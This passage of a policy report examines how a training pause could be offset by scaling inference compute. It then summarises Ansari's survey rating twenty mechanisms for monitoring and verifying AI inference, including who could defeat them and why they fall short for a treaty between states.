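A halt to training would not stop approved models from becoming more useful. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget let the best models complete tasks about seven times as long. The models themselves were unchanged, so an inspector who reran the computation to check which model produced the output would have found nothing wrong.

A pause would also free a lot of chips. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, about a fifth of compute goes to serving customers and about two-thirds to making AI more capable. If the company also used that two-thirds to serve customers, it would have about four times as much compute for inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, quadrupling the inference compute used on each task has about the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute by 2.6. At the historical rate of a doubling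 every six months, training compute grows that much in about eight months.

On this estimate, a pause lasting years would still hold back most of the progress that larger training runs would have brought. But the few users willing to spend a thousand times the usual amount on one task would gain much more than the average user, at least until the returns levelled off. Developers could also improve the software that agents work with, and agents could design better training methods for when the pause ended.

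It also matters whether anyone trains a model on the outputs, because Ord's distinction between inference at deployment and inference inside training depends on this. Rerunning the computation cannot show it, because an answer looks the same whether a customer reads it or a developer saves it as training data.

An agreement could also limit the tokens used per task, the number of agents working together or the purposes they serve. *A system overview* says that its records could support checks on approved scaffolding and forbidden uses as well as approved models. But enforcing a ban on certain uses requires a person or program to examine customers' requests, which raises the same privacy problem that makes identity checks awkward for inference.

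### How ready the tools are

Ansari's survey, from September 2026, covers twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying it or enforcing rules on it. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated each one on a four-point scale:

1. Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product.
2. Near-term: the technology exists, but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up.
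3. Requires research and development: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

The ratings draw on academic work and on documents from four companies. Where the sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms have commercial foundations in use today, but the top rating means only that the technology exists. For example, a company may already keep detailed logs for billing, but a regulator relying on them must also know that nobody has altered them.

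A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. Only one person rated the other thirteen. The two raters agreed exactly on five of the seven and differed by one point on the other two, with the second rater more cautious both times. Ansari reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises small differences only lightly. Without the weighting it is 0.53. Seven items are too few for either figure to be precise, and Ansari warns against reading much into the exact number.

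The survey also classifies those who might try to defeat each mechanism by three levels of capability and four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. The mechanisms withstand users of low or medium capability if the deploying company cooperates. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the safeguards inside it, but controls on the platform that runs it may still work.

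Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. A treaty between the United States and China would have to handle this situation, since each government would control the data centres that the other wanted to check. Companies' existing tools might be enough for a domestic regulator overseeing a cooperative company, but a treaty would need equipment that works even when the host country wants it to fail.
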